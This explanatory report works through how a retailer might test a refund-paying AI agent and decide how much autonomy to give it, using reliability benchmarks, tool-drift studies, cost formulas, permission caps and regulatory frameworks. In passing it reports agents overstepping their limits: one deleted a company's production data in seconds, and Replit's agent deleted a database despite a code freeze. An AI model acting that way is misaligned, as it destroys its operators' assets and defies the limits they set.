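Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. It also received five rewordings of each task, which GPT-4o had written with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In separate runs, software injected faults into 20% of tool calls, or changed the names and formats in the tools' responses. Afterwards the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked for rule violations. These tests produced twelve metrics in four dimensions.

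| Dimension | Metrics | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same use of resources | Outcomes varied between runs for every model; agents chose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Share of normal accuracy kept under tool faults, altered formats, and rewording | Most models coped with faults and formats; rewording still hurt many |
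| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination (whether confidence separates successes from failures); Brier score, which combines the two | Calibration improved in recent models; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench |

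The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an average would hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even though accuracy rose steadily on both. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

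Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency won't take care of itself, because current models are far from always right. They accept that an agent that was always right would also be perfectly consistent. The newest models they tested date from the spring of 2026, before GPT-6, so a retailer choosing an agent now should run these tests itself instead of relying on the published scores.

Agents may have done well on tool faults partly because the test was easy. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool call retries up to three times after a fault, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as failures. Nine in ten of the faults were also obvious ones, such as timeouts and error messages. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their changes are only a subset of what agents face in practice.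 The retailer should also test less obvious faults, for instance by putting the dispatch date in the delivery-date field for 50 orders and counting how many decisions change.

Robustness scores are ratios of success rates, so they can also hide expensive changes. If rewording lowers the refund agent's success rate from 97% to 94%, its robustness score is an excellent 0.97, but its errors double and their monthly cost rises from $18,000 to $36,000.

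The rewording test, by contrast, may be unfairly hard. GPT-4o was instructed to keep all the information in each task, but the only automatic quality filter the paper describes removed rewordings shorter than ten characters. If a rewording leaves out the order number, the agent is not at fault for failing. Staff should therefore read a sample of the rewordings before blaming the agent.

### Benchmarks that change the tools themselves

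Changes to real tools go beyond date formats. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied servers that give agents access to tools through the Model Context Protocol. They checked remotely hosted servers every week for three months, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also examined the release histories of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

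Old versions of servers often no longer run, so Liu and colleagues built their benchmark on simulated updates. A language model edited the code of 123 servers, choosing from 11 kinds of change found in the release histories, such as adding a tool or rewriting its description. Twelve models then attempted the same 201 tasks on the original servers, on the servers after three rounds of edits, and on the servers after five. Another language model graded their work from 1 to 10.

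On the original servers, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored about 7.2. After five rounds of edits, GPT-5.4 had lost 13.7% of its score and Sonnet 14.4%, but Opus only 5.3%. A test on unchanged tools would have given the retailer no reason to prefer Opus. Some weak models' scores hardly changed, but only because they were already low. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 3.38 before the edits and 3.41 after.

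The agents still knew how to call a tool. They mostly went wrong in planning and in interpreting results, where errors rose by about a third. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. It originally searched by city and found them all. After the tool's description was edited to mention that the agent could look up station codes, it looked some up, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains.

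Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, instead changed a simulated online shop in stages. Their software first added new capabilities, then added shortcuts to existing information, and then removed some tools. They ran 50 such sequences, which produced 200 versions of the shop and 3,000 tasks. They did the same on a smaller scale for airline booking. The table gives the share of task steps that agents completed in the shop.

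| Model | Original shop | Capabilities added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

Li and colleagues compare each version with the original shop, and by that measure removing tools hurt every model except Gemini. But the removals came last, so the version just before them is arguably a better baseline. Compared with that version, all five models did worse after the removals, and GPT-5 fell by 32 points. GPT-5 also made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1 in the original shop, because it kept retrying tools that no longer existed. These comparisons are imperfect because the software generated new tasks for each version, and some versions may have had easier tasks.

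The two benchmarks seem to disagree about whether adding or removing tools does more harm, probably because the two teams added and removed different things. In Liu and colleagues' results, adding tools did the most damage, lowering scores by about one point out of ten, while removing them had almost no effect. In the simulated shop, agents mostly coped with additions but struggled with removals. Liu and colleagues mainly removed redundant tools from the servers and kept the core functions, whereas the shop lost tools that agents had relied on. A new tool is probably most harmful when it resembles one the agent already uses.

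*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* supports that last point with separate tests of each kind of change on Qwen3.5-9B. Renaming parameters lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and editing descriptions by 1.3, but adding a single tool with a similar description lowered it by 4.7. Nearly all the resulting failures were calls that software could recognize as invalid or incomplete. The retailer can stop such calls with a simple check, whereas a refund under an outdated policy looks valid. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, lost only 2.5 points under a harsher mix of changes.

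Training an agent on one set of tools can make it more fragile. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports on small models trained to do simulated household tasks with 13 tools. The models still mostly worked when the tools were renamed. But when the 13 tools were merged into 5 that did the same things, one model's success rate fell by 17 to 48 percentage points, depending on how much guidance it had received during training. With a different training method and little guidance, the same model succeeded on 2.7% of tasks after the merger, compared with 13.5% without any such training. Larger models may be less fragile, but a retailer that trains a small, cheap model on its own tools should take this risk seriously.

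Agents seem to cope well with changes in form, such as new names, new formats and clear error messages. They have more trouble when a change requires them to make a different choice, because a similar tool has appeared or a familiar one has been removed. Memory can help or hurt. In the simulated shop, agents given records of their work on earlier versions usually made fewer tool calls but did not succeed more often, and sometimes succeeded less. On the edited servers, a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score from 6.24 to 6.71. An agent that keeps notes should take each test twice, once with its old notes and once without.

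These benchmarks change the tools, but the retailer's most expensive change so far was to a rule. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes the rules while the agent is working, and it includes newer models, among them GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol. In the default setting, the agent decides how often to probe for changes. Other settings keep the rules fixed, reveal evidence that the default setting hides, or force the agent to probe regularly. Comparing these settings can help distinguish an agent that never looks for a new rule from one that finds the rule but can't apply it. The retailer can make a similar comparison with its own records.

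### Replaying a past policy change

A time-split test shows how an agent's performance decays over many months, while a replay is used to examine its performance around one known event. Suppose one of last year's four policy changes shortened the return window from 60 days to 30. The retailer restores its policy and order records as they stood on each day, from two weeks before the change to two weeks after, and has the agent decide the return requests from that period in order.

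Like the time-split test, this test should run the agent with and without the new policy. It should also include a third run in which the policy arrives a week late. About 460 requests in the two weeks after the change should get a different answer than they would have before it. If the error rate rises even when the agent receives the policy on time, sending the policy sooner won't help.

Some of the most useful requests are from customers who bought something before the change and returned it afterwards. If the policy doesn't specify whether they still have 60 days, the replay has revealed a gap that the retailer needs to fill before any agent or employee can decide correctly.

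Staff decisions from those weeks are unreliable for grading the agent, because some staff probably kept using the old policy for a few days. Someone should decide the 460 affected requests again under the new policy, which costs about $1,840.

Replaying a change to the order system is harder, because the old version may no longer run. The retailer can use recorded responses instead, but only for requests that someone made at the time. If staff looked up an order by its number and the agent searches by the customer's email address, there is no recorded response to return.

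### Running the agent beside staff

In the last test, the agent works on today's requests but can't act on its decisions. A stand-in for the payment tool records each proposed refund and returns a normal confirmation, so the agent continues as if it had paid. Staff handle the same requests and make the real decisions.

Staff shouldn't see the agent's proposal until they have decided. Last month they saw every proposal before approving or correcting it, and people often accept a plausible suggestion they wouldn't have come up with themselves. The refund example assumes that reviewers catch every error, but an independent trial doesn't need that assumption. If the agent errs on 3% of requests and staff err on 2%, they will disagree on about 490 of the 10,000 requests, and a second employee can settle those for about $1,960. If the errors are independent, the agent and staff will both be wrong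 on only about six requests a month. The trial will miss the errors they both make, and there will probably be more than six because a confusing request can mislead both.

A side-by-side trial gives the agent real requests that nobody selected or rewrote, along with whatever faults the order system has that week. It is less useful for testing conversations. If the agent would ask for a photo of a torn seam and the employee doesn't, nobody learns what the photo would have shown. The retailer should count such cases separately instead of guessing how they would have ended.

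Because a policy change happens about every three months, a one-month trial has roughly a one in three chance of including one. The retailer can extend the trial until a change occurs, or accept that its evidence about policy changes comes from replays.

### Retesting after a model update

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested, so Pan and colleagues want organizations to document every change and retest whatever it affects. For the refund agent, that could mean the following.

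| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The vendor's model | Everything, with the old and new versions side by side |
| The agent's instructions | Repeated requests, rewording and replays |
| One tool | Requests that use the tool, including with faults |
| The returns policy | The affected requests, once staff have corrected the stored answers |
| Nothing that anyone knows of | A sample of stored and recent requests every month |

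A model update is an awkward case because the vendor decides when it happens. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose that when a vendor releases a new version, a financial firm should suspend the agent, discard the baseline used to monitor its reasoning, repeat the tests and reinstate the agent only if it passes. They allow no exceptions for agents in the two higher-risk tiers. The reasoning is sound, since a baseline from one model may not apply to another, but they tested their framework only in a simulation with artificial data.

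Suspending the agent immediately would also be hard on the retailer, because its staff can review only a fraction of the daily requests. It would be better to keep the old version running until the new one passes. For that, the vendor must announce updates in advance and keep old versions available for a while, and the retailer can ask for both in its contract.

A newer version of a model isn't necessarily steadier when its tools change. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 7.23 on the original tools and GPT-5.1 scored 6.28, but their scores fell by similar proportions over five rounds of tool changes, 13.7% and 15.3%. Rabanser and colleagues recommend automated retests of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety after an update, because measuring accuracy alone can miss changes in these.

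The retest should compare the versions request by request. Suppose the old version errs on 30 of 1,000 stored requests and the new one on 25. If only 10 errors are common to both, the new version has fixed 20 old errors and introduced 15 new ones. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap of five or more errors about half the time. At 15 per 1,000 requests, the new errors would number 150 a month and cost $9,000, and they may be of a kind that staff have never seen.

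Some of those differences may come from the agent's own inconsistency, so the retailer should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 30 requests, inconsistency alone could explain most of the 35 differences between the old and new versions.

The retailer has plenty of cases to test for ordinary errors. It needs about 1,500 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5%, and it has 10,000 with known answers from last month alone. But even all 10,000 are too few to test for serious errors, which might occur once in 10,000 requests.

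### How the tests can mislead

Simulated changes are probably milder than real ones. Liu and colleagues' simulated updates preserved each tool's original functions, but many of the real servers in their survey stopped working altogether. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* compares its simulated changes with 11 entries from the changelogs of Notion and Stripe. Nine had a direct or close equivalent among the simulated changes, but the other two were larger restructurings that the study left out. Those may well be the dangerous ones, judging by what happened when Kim and colleagues merged their 13 tools.

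Liu and colleagues also report some evidence on the other side. They tested three models on 50 real older versions of servers, and scores were 4.1% to 12.3% lower than on the current versions, similar to the losses from simulated updates. However, they had to exclude versions that no longer ran, which removes the worst failures. The comparison also goes backward in time, and models may score lower on an older version simply because it lacks a feature the task needs.

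Test sets become outdated too. Suppose the retailer keeps using last month's stored answers after it shortens the return window. An agent that still applies the old policy will outscore one that correctly applies the new policy, 97% to about 88%. A test can also be wrong from the start. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. On the corrected set, the agents' confidence matched their results better, since confident, correct answers no longer counted as mistakes.

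A retailer that adjusts its agent's instructions until the agent handles all 200 test requests correctly has learned little about how the agent will handle the other 9,800. The retailer should set some requests aside and use them only for the final check.

The hardest thing to test is how people will react to the agent. A replay uses requests that customers wrote when staff made the decisions. In a side-by-side trial, customers still see only the staff's decisions, so neither test shows how they would react to the agent's. The surge in false lost-parcel claims described earlier could therefore follow even a perfect result on all these tests.

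Having the agent handle a random 5% of payment requests would show how customers really react to it while limiting losses, but they might react less than they would to a full rollout, since a fraudster would reach the agent only one time in twenty. Giving it all the requests from one small region would be more realistic, because customers there could compare results and work out what the agent accepts.

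## Deciding how much autonomy to grant

The retailer now has three error rates for the same agent. Staff found errors in 3% of last month's proposals, results from the second half of the month suggested a rate of 3.8%, and rewording the requests raised the rate to 6%. To decide whether the agent may act alone, the retailer has to compare the cost of these errors with the cost of preventing them.

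### The cost of acting alone

Let p be the agent's error rate, L the average cost of an error and c the cost of reviewing one case. If review catches every error, the agent should act alone when

p × L < c

With L at $60 and c at $4, the two sides are equal when p is 4/60, or 6.7%.

| Evidence | Error rate | Cost per case of acting alone | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's checks | 3% | $1.80 | Act alone |
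| The latest half month | 3.8% | $2.28 | Act alone |
| Reworded requests | 6% | $3.60 | Act alone, barely |
| A new kind of fraud spreads | 8% | $4.80 | Review |
| The return window shrinks and nobody tells the agent | 12.7% | $7.62 | Review |

Staff checked 10,000 requests, so chance could easily have moved the 3% rate by about a third of a percentage point, but not by much more. Measuring it more precisely wouldn't change the choice, which depends on how likely the rate is to more than double. That likelihood depends on the environment.

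In the last row, the retailer also has a better option than reviewing every request. Nine requests in ten don't involve the shorter return window, and they still cost $1.80 each. The tenth costs $60, because the agent always gets it wrong. Software can pick out these requests by the age of the order, and if staff review only those, at $4 each, the average cost falls to $2.02 (0.9 × $1.80 + 0.1 × $4). So when the overall error rate passes 6.7%, the retailer should find out which requests are causing the errors before it takes back the whole task.

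### Why a volatile task can be the safer one

The same arithmetic shows how much volatility the retailer can tolerate. In normal times, letting the agent act alone saves $2.20 a case, or $264,000 over a year's 120,000 requests. The shorter return window cost an extra $1,940 a day. Four changes that bad in a year would use up the whole saving only if each went unnoticed for about 34 days. If someone noticed each one after a week, the four would cost about $54,000, leaving the retailer about $210,000 better off.

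People notice a change sooner when the work is easy to check. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents. Coding agents get feedback quickly because their code can be tested. One team's AI agent for insurance gets feedback only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' care, so even a small change could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed.

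Errors cost less when they can be reversed. If the retailer could recover a third of every wrong payment, an error would cost $40 and the break-even rate would rise to 10%. Speed also matters because people need time to step in. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production data in nine seconds, so hourly log checks would not have stopped it. The retailer can hold each payment for a day to give staff time to cancel a batch that looks wrong.

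Here are two more invented tasks, one volatile and one very stable.

| | Tagging products for search | Deleting expired accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How often the task changes | Weekly, with fashion | Hardly ever |
| Error rate | 5% to 20% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Cost of an error | $0.50 | $500,000, for a large client's records |
| Cost per case of acting alone | At most $0.10 | $10 |
| Cost per case of review | $1 | $4 |

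The retailer should let the tagging agent work alone, even though it is wrong up to one time in five and its error rate is unpredictable. Shoppers will notice a winter coat listed among the sandals, and anyone can fix the tag. A person should approve every deletion, although the deletion agent is almost never wrong and its rules never change.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, takes a similar view. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners whose title is the US government's new term for AI, suggests classifying an agent by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it. The OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft documents.

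### Capping the rare disaster

The refund agent could also make a disastrous error. Suppose that on one request in 10,000 it issues a mistaken bulk refund, for example by paying everyone who bought a faulty kettle when only one customer complained. If each such error costs $50,000, it adds $5 to the average cost per request. Letting the agent act alone now costs $6.80 per request, so review is cheaper even in calm times.

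More testing won't justify the plan. After ordinary errors, the agent leaves a margin of $2.20 a case, so bulk refunds would have to be rarer than one in about 22,700 requests to stay within that margin. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 68,000 requests without a bulk refund, or nearly seven months, but the returns policy changes every three months.

A permission cap works much faster. If the payment system blocks bulk payments and any refund above $200, the same mistake costs at most $200, or 2 cents a case on average.

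| | No cap | $200 cap, no bulk payments |
|---|---|---|
| Calm times, 3% ordinary errors | $6.80 | $1.82 |
| After a change, 8% ordinary errors | $9.80 | $4.82 |

The cap makes autonomy worthwhile again when conditions are stable. It doesn't affect the 8%, because those errors are all small, so the retailer still has to watch for change.

Requests above $200 now go to staff. If they make up 3% of the total, they raise the daily queue from 17 to 27. The extra reviews are worthwhile because each costs $4, while a refund above $200 carries an expected loss of more than $6 at a 3% error rate.

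The cap has to be in the payment system and not just in the agent's instructions. Replit's agent had been told about the code freeze and deleted the database anyway. A cap on single payments also isn't enough, since an agent that refunds the same $200 order fifty times still loses $10,000. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) makes the general point that an organization may allow each step in a sequence and still forbid the combination. Its example is a person who may draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. The refund agent therefore also needs a limit of one refund per order, and a daily limit not far above the total it normally pays out.

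### A matrix for choosing the level

Organizations with dozens of tasks may not want to estimate the cost of every error. *HAIF*, the Human–AI Integration Framework (Bara, 2026), offers a lookup table instead. The framework has four tiers. In Tier 1, the AI helps a person do the work. In Tier 2, the AI produces the work and a person reviews all of it before it goes out. In Tier 3, people check a sample afterwards. In Tier 4, the AI works independently within set limits, and people handle exceptions and audit periodically.

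A team rates the task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, and how well the AI has done on this kind of task. The team then chooses the column based on the consequences of an error.

| Structure, verifiability, record | Low consequence | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
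| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Record unproven | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |

Refunds are well defined, and the agent has an established record, but verifiability is only medium because nobody can be sure about lost parcels. Bara counts an error that reaches someone outside the organization at moderate cost as a medium consequence, so the refund agent falls in Tier 2 and staff review every payment. The cost comparison favored the opposite, because checking a $60 refund costs more than it saves, and the matrix doesn't include the price of review. A retailer that treated capped refunds as low-consequence would get Tier 3, which is closer to the result of the cost comparison.

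Tier 3 would require more reviews than staff can do. Bara recommends checking 20% of the output at first. The agent handles about 306 requests a day, so staff would check about 61 of them. Adding the 27 requests a day that already go to staff brings the total to 88 reviews, and staff can do 50. Bara's rule for this situation is to change the plan and keep the checks. Covering the other 38 daily reviews would cost about $4,600 a month, which the retailer can afford because the agent saves it $21,800 a month.

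Promotion is deliberately slow. An agent needs three work cycles without trouble to reach Tier 2, five more to reach Tier 3 and another eight to reach Tier 4. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it without approval. Slow promotion and fast demotion make sense for a task that changes. If a cycle lasts two weeks, as in Bara's illustration, the last promotion takes 16 weeks, while the returns policy changes about every 13 weeks. If a retailer restarted the count after each policy change, the agent would never reach Tier 4, which is probably right for a task that changes this often.

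For less serious problems, though, demotion is too slow, because the error rate must first stay above its threshold for two cycles in a row. Over those four weeks, the shorter return window would cost $54,000. None of the four ratings covers how often the task changes, although Bara mentions drift as a reason to reassess a tier. Nobody has tested the framework in the field, and Bara describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates.

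### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines autonomy by what is left for the user to do.

| User's role | Division of work | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | An employee asks the agent to find an order |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent takes torn seams, the employee takes lost parcels |
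| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice | The agent asks how to read an unclear rule |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or the action is consequential | The agent pays up to $200 and asks above that |
| Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off | The agent pays everything |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before each action, or let a weak one run unattended if its job is simple enough. A better model therefore justifies moving the retailer's agent up a level only if it reduces the expected losses on this task, including after a policy change.

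With the cap in place, the retailer's staff are approvers for large refunds. Feng and colleagues worry that people in this role stop paying attention and approve whatever appears. The retailer would then pay $4 for an approval without a real review. It could test for this by adding a few wrong proposals to the queue and counting how many staff approve.

They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate covers one set of tools and one environment, and the developer has to renew it if either changes. To find the right level, an evaluator first runs the agent without help, then gradually adds human involvement until the agent reaches a target success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs under the test conditions, so if the retailer ran the test in a quiet month, it would have to repeat the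 test on a replayed policy change.

### Thresholds that rise with severity

A single level of autonomy is often too crude for a whole task. The refund agent, for example, sends both status updates and money, and these actions differ in severity. In April 2026 Armesto and Kolb proposed setting a separate threshold for each action. An agent may take an action on its own only if the probability that the action is authorized is at least α(R), where R is the action's severity and α never falls as R rises. "Authorized" means that the agent has understood the request, used acceptable evidence and followed a permitted method, and that it has the authority to act. In their example, a travel agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200 and the seat and fare data are less than 15 minutes old. The time limit accounts for how quickly seats and fares change.

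They don't say what α should be, and the paper is conceptual, with no trial behind it. But the cost comparison supplies a candidate. Acting alone is worthwhile when the chance of being right is at least

1 − c / L

| Action | Loss if wrong | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send a status update | $2 | None, since review costs more than the error |
| Pay a typical refund | $60 | 93.3% |
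| Pay a $200 refund | $200 | 98% |
| Issue a bulk refund | $50,000 | 99.992% |

An agent that is right 97% of the time qualifies for the first two actions but not quite for the third. If it is equally accurate on refunds of every size, and a wrong refund loses the full amount, it should act alone only up to $133 ($4 / 0.03). The retailer's $200 cap is therefore somewhat high, but the excess costs at most $2 a case. When the error rate rises to 8%, the same formula gives a limit of $50. After a change, the retailer can therefore lower the cap rather than choose between full autonomy and none.

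### Error budgets

Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* popularized a simple way for software operations teams to decide when to take risks. A team sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and treats the remaining 0.1% as an allowance for failures. While some of the allowance is left, engineers may release new features. Once it is used up, risky releases stop until the service is back within its target. Because everyone agrees on the target beforehand, the team doesn't have to argue about whether to stop releases when things are going badly.

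The retailer could give the agent a budget of 400 errors a month, or $24,000. Ordinary errors would use about 300 of those. While the agent stays within the budget, the retailer may use it for new products or try a new model, but it stops these experiments when the budget runs out. If the return window shrinks on the first of the month and nobody tells the agent, errors rise from 10 to 42 a day and use up the budget in under ten days.

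In software, most of the danger comes from the team's own releases, so stopping them helps. The refund agent's errors may instead come from fraudsters or the policy team, and cancelling the retailer's experiments won't stop those. When the error budget runs out, the retailer should therefore also reduce what the agent may do, for example by lowering its cap.

Errors are also harder to count. A web server records its failures, but after handover the retailer has only its random sample of 600 requests a month, in which staff can expect to find 18 errors. If the retailer treats the error budget as used up at 25 or more errors, chance alone would trigger that rule in about one ordinary month in fifteen, which seems tolerable.

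The error budget should be in dollars, because a count would treat all errors as equal. One mistaken bulk refund costs as much as 833 ordinary errors, which is more than two months' budget.

### What organizations do

Most teams that had deployed agents by 2025 gave them little autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* collected 306 survey responses between July and October of that year, 86 of which concerned agents in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than 5. About half (52%) mainly serve the organization's own employees. People check the output in 74% of cases, often alongside an automated check.

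The interviewed teams limit the damage an agent can do. One team's agent reads live systems and writes bug reports but can't change anything. Others let an agent write only in an isolated copy, where software checks the result before it reaches production. Sixteen of the 20 teams define the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one lets its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment. At least one team runs old models beside new ones, because an upgrade can break a workflow that depended on the old model's behavior.

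Not every respondent answered every question, and the 74% comes from just 31 people, so chance alone could move it by about 15 points. The researchers found many participants through their own contacts and events. They finished collecting data in November 2025, and models have improved so much since then that agents probably run for longer now. Anthropic's early 2026 study of its own coding agent found that experienced users more often let it work without approving each action.

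The number of steps is also a poor measure of risk. The refund agent's five steps would put it among the more tightly controlled agents in the survey, but its last step is a payment, which could cost $50,000 without a cap. A research agent might take 200 steps and, at worst, produce a bad memo.

The survey gives little sign that teams had compared the costs. Only 39% had measured their agent against existing software or people doing the same work. Teams that let their agents make few decisions may well have been right to do so, but most of them couldn't show it with numbers.

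### Change after approval in banking and medicine

Banks and medical device makers have had to decide what to do when an approved model or the conditions around it change. US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, ongoing monitoring evaluates whether a model still performs as expected as products, clients, data and market conditions change. If it doesn't, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. Banks normally validate a model before first use, but if an urgent need makes that impossible, they should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The timing of later validation depends partly on how often the model changes.

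That would suit the refund agent quite well, but the guidance doesn't cover it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to base suitable controls on their own risk practices. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it does cover. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, says the guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of agents.

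The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, considering reversibility, autonomy and the scope of permissions. Monitoring may cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance. These steps are optional, because the framework creates no new expectations for banks. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has also published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

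The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize changes to a medical device in advance. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to market a device. The plan describes the modifications the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

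| | US bank guidance | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|
| When someone decides how to handle a change | Mostly when it happens | Before the product is on the market |
| Who decides | The bank | The manufacturer proposes, the FDA authorizes |
| Changes in the environment | Explicitly part of monitoring | Not the main subject, which is changes to the device |
| Force | None of its own | A condition of marketing the device |

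A retailer could borrow from both. Its plan might say that if the return window changes to anything between 14 and 90 days, the owner updates the instructions, staff replay a few hundred affected requests, and the agent resumes without further approval if it gets no more than 3% of them wrong. If the retailer starts offering store credit, which the plan doesn't mention, the agent leaves those requests to staff until someone makes a new decision. But such a plan works only for changes somebody foresaw and then noticed. For new kinds of fraud, the retailer needs the sort of monitoring the bank guidance describes.

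### Does caution cost too much?

Reviewing every refund costs $40,000 a month, while the capped agent loses $18,200. A manager who insists on full review therefore wastes $21,800 a month, and that waste won't appear in any incident report. Bara lists such under-delegation as a failure alongside over-delegation. Customers also wait longer for their money. Some of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed said their agents were ten times as fast as people, even when the agents took minutes to respond.

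Review is also less effective in practice than in the refund example. If staff catch only half of the agent's errors, the break-even rate doubles to 13.3%, and the agent should keep acting alone even after the return window shrinks. Feng and colleagues add that people can make the result worse when the material is too complex for them to follow.

A false alarm costs the retailer $733 for each day of unnecessary review (333 × $2.20), while missing a rise in the error rate to 8% costs $266 a day (333 × $0.80). The retailer should therefore require review only if it is more than 73% sure that the error rate has risen to 8%.

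This argument is mostly right for small, capped refunds, but the 73% threshold depends on how bad the change is. If the change means an error rate of 12.7%, a day of unwarranted autonomy costs about $1,205, and the retailer should step in once it is 38% sure. If bulk refunds are possible, the retailer should never have let the agent act alone. Capping refunds makes it reasonable to grant this much autonomy, and costs far less than the full review criticized in the argument.

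The calculation also leaves out losses that fall on other people. A customer whose valid claim the agent refuses may lose $100, while the retailer loses a little goodwill. If the average error costs customers another $40, L rises to $100 and the break-even error rate falls from 6.7% to 4%. The agent still qualifies at last month's 3%, but only just qualifies at the 3.8% from the latest half month.

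## Letting the agent decline single cases

Comparing the agent's error rate with the break-even rate of 6.7% shows whether staff should review all refunds or none, and the same comparison works for a single refund. If the agent has a 1% chance of being wrong about a torn seam and a 30% chance of being wrong about a lost parcel, it can settle the first and leave the second to staff. Whether this works depends on how well the agent can tell which refunds it is likely to get wrong.

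### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, published the standard rule for this choice in 1970. If p is now the chance that the agent is wrong about one particular case, the agent should pass that case to a person when

p × L > c

With an error cost (L) of $60 and a review cost (c) of $4, that means any refund with more than a 6.7% chance of error. Suppose 100 requests fall into three groups:

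| Requests | Chance of error | Expected errors | Cost if the agent acts | Cost if staff review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1% | 0.8 | $48 | $320 |
| 15 | 5% | 0.75 | $45 | $60 |
| 5 | 30% | 1.5 | $90 | $20 |

An agent that acts on all 100 requests makes about three errors, which cost $183. If it declines the last five, it makes 1.55 errors on the other 95, a rate of 1.6%, and the total cost falls to $113, including the reviews. It should still act on the 15 requests in the middle group, because reviewing them would cost $60 and prevent only $45 of errors.

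The saving depends entirely on the agent declining the right five requests. Five chosen at random would cost $20 to review but contain only about $9 of errors.

Suppose the retailer stops refunding goods bought with a discount code, and nobody tells the agent. Many requests in the middle group involve such goods, so the group's true error rate rises to 38%. By Chow's rule, all 15 should now go to staff. But the agent can only apply the rule to its own estimate, which is still 5% because the requests look the same as before. It declines the same five requests and gets 6.5 of the other 95 wrong, a rate of 6.8%. The total cost is now $410, slightly more than the $400 cost of reviewing everything. If the agent's estimate had risen with the true rate, it would have declined 20 requests and the total cost would have been $128.

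### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows what would happen at every possible threshold. To draw one, the retailer sorts checked decisions from the agent's most confident to its least confident. It then calculates the error rate among the most confident 80%, the most confident 95%, and so on. Here are three points on the refund agent's curve, before and after the rule about discount codes:

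| Coverage | Error rate before | Error rate after | Cost per 100 before | Cost per 100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% | 1.0% | $128 | $128 |
| 95% | 1.6% | 6.8% | $113 | $410 |
| 100% | 3.05% | 8.0% | $183 | $480 |

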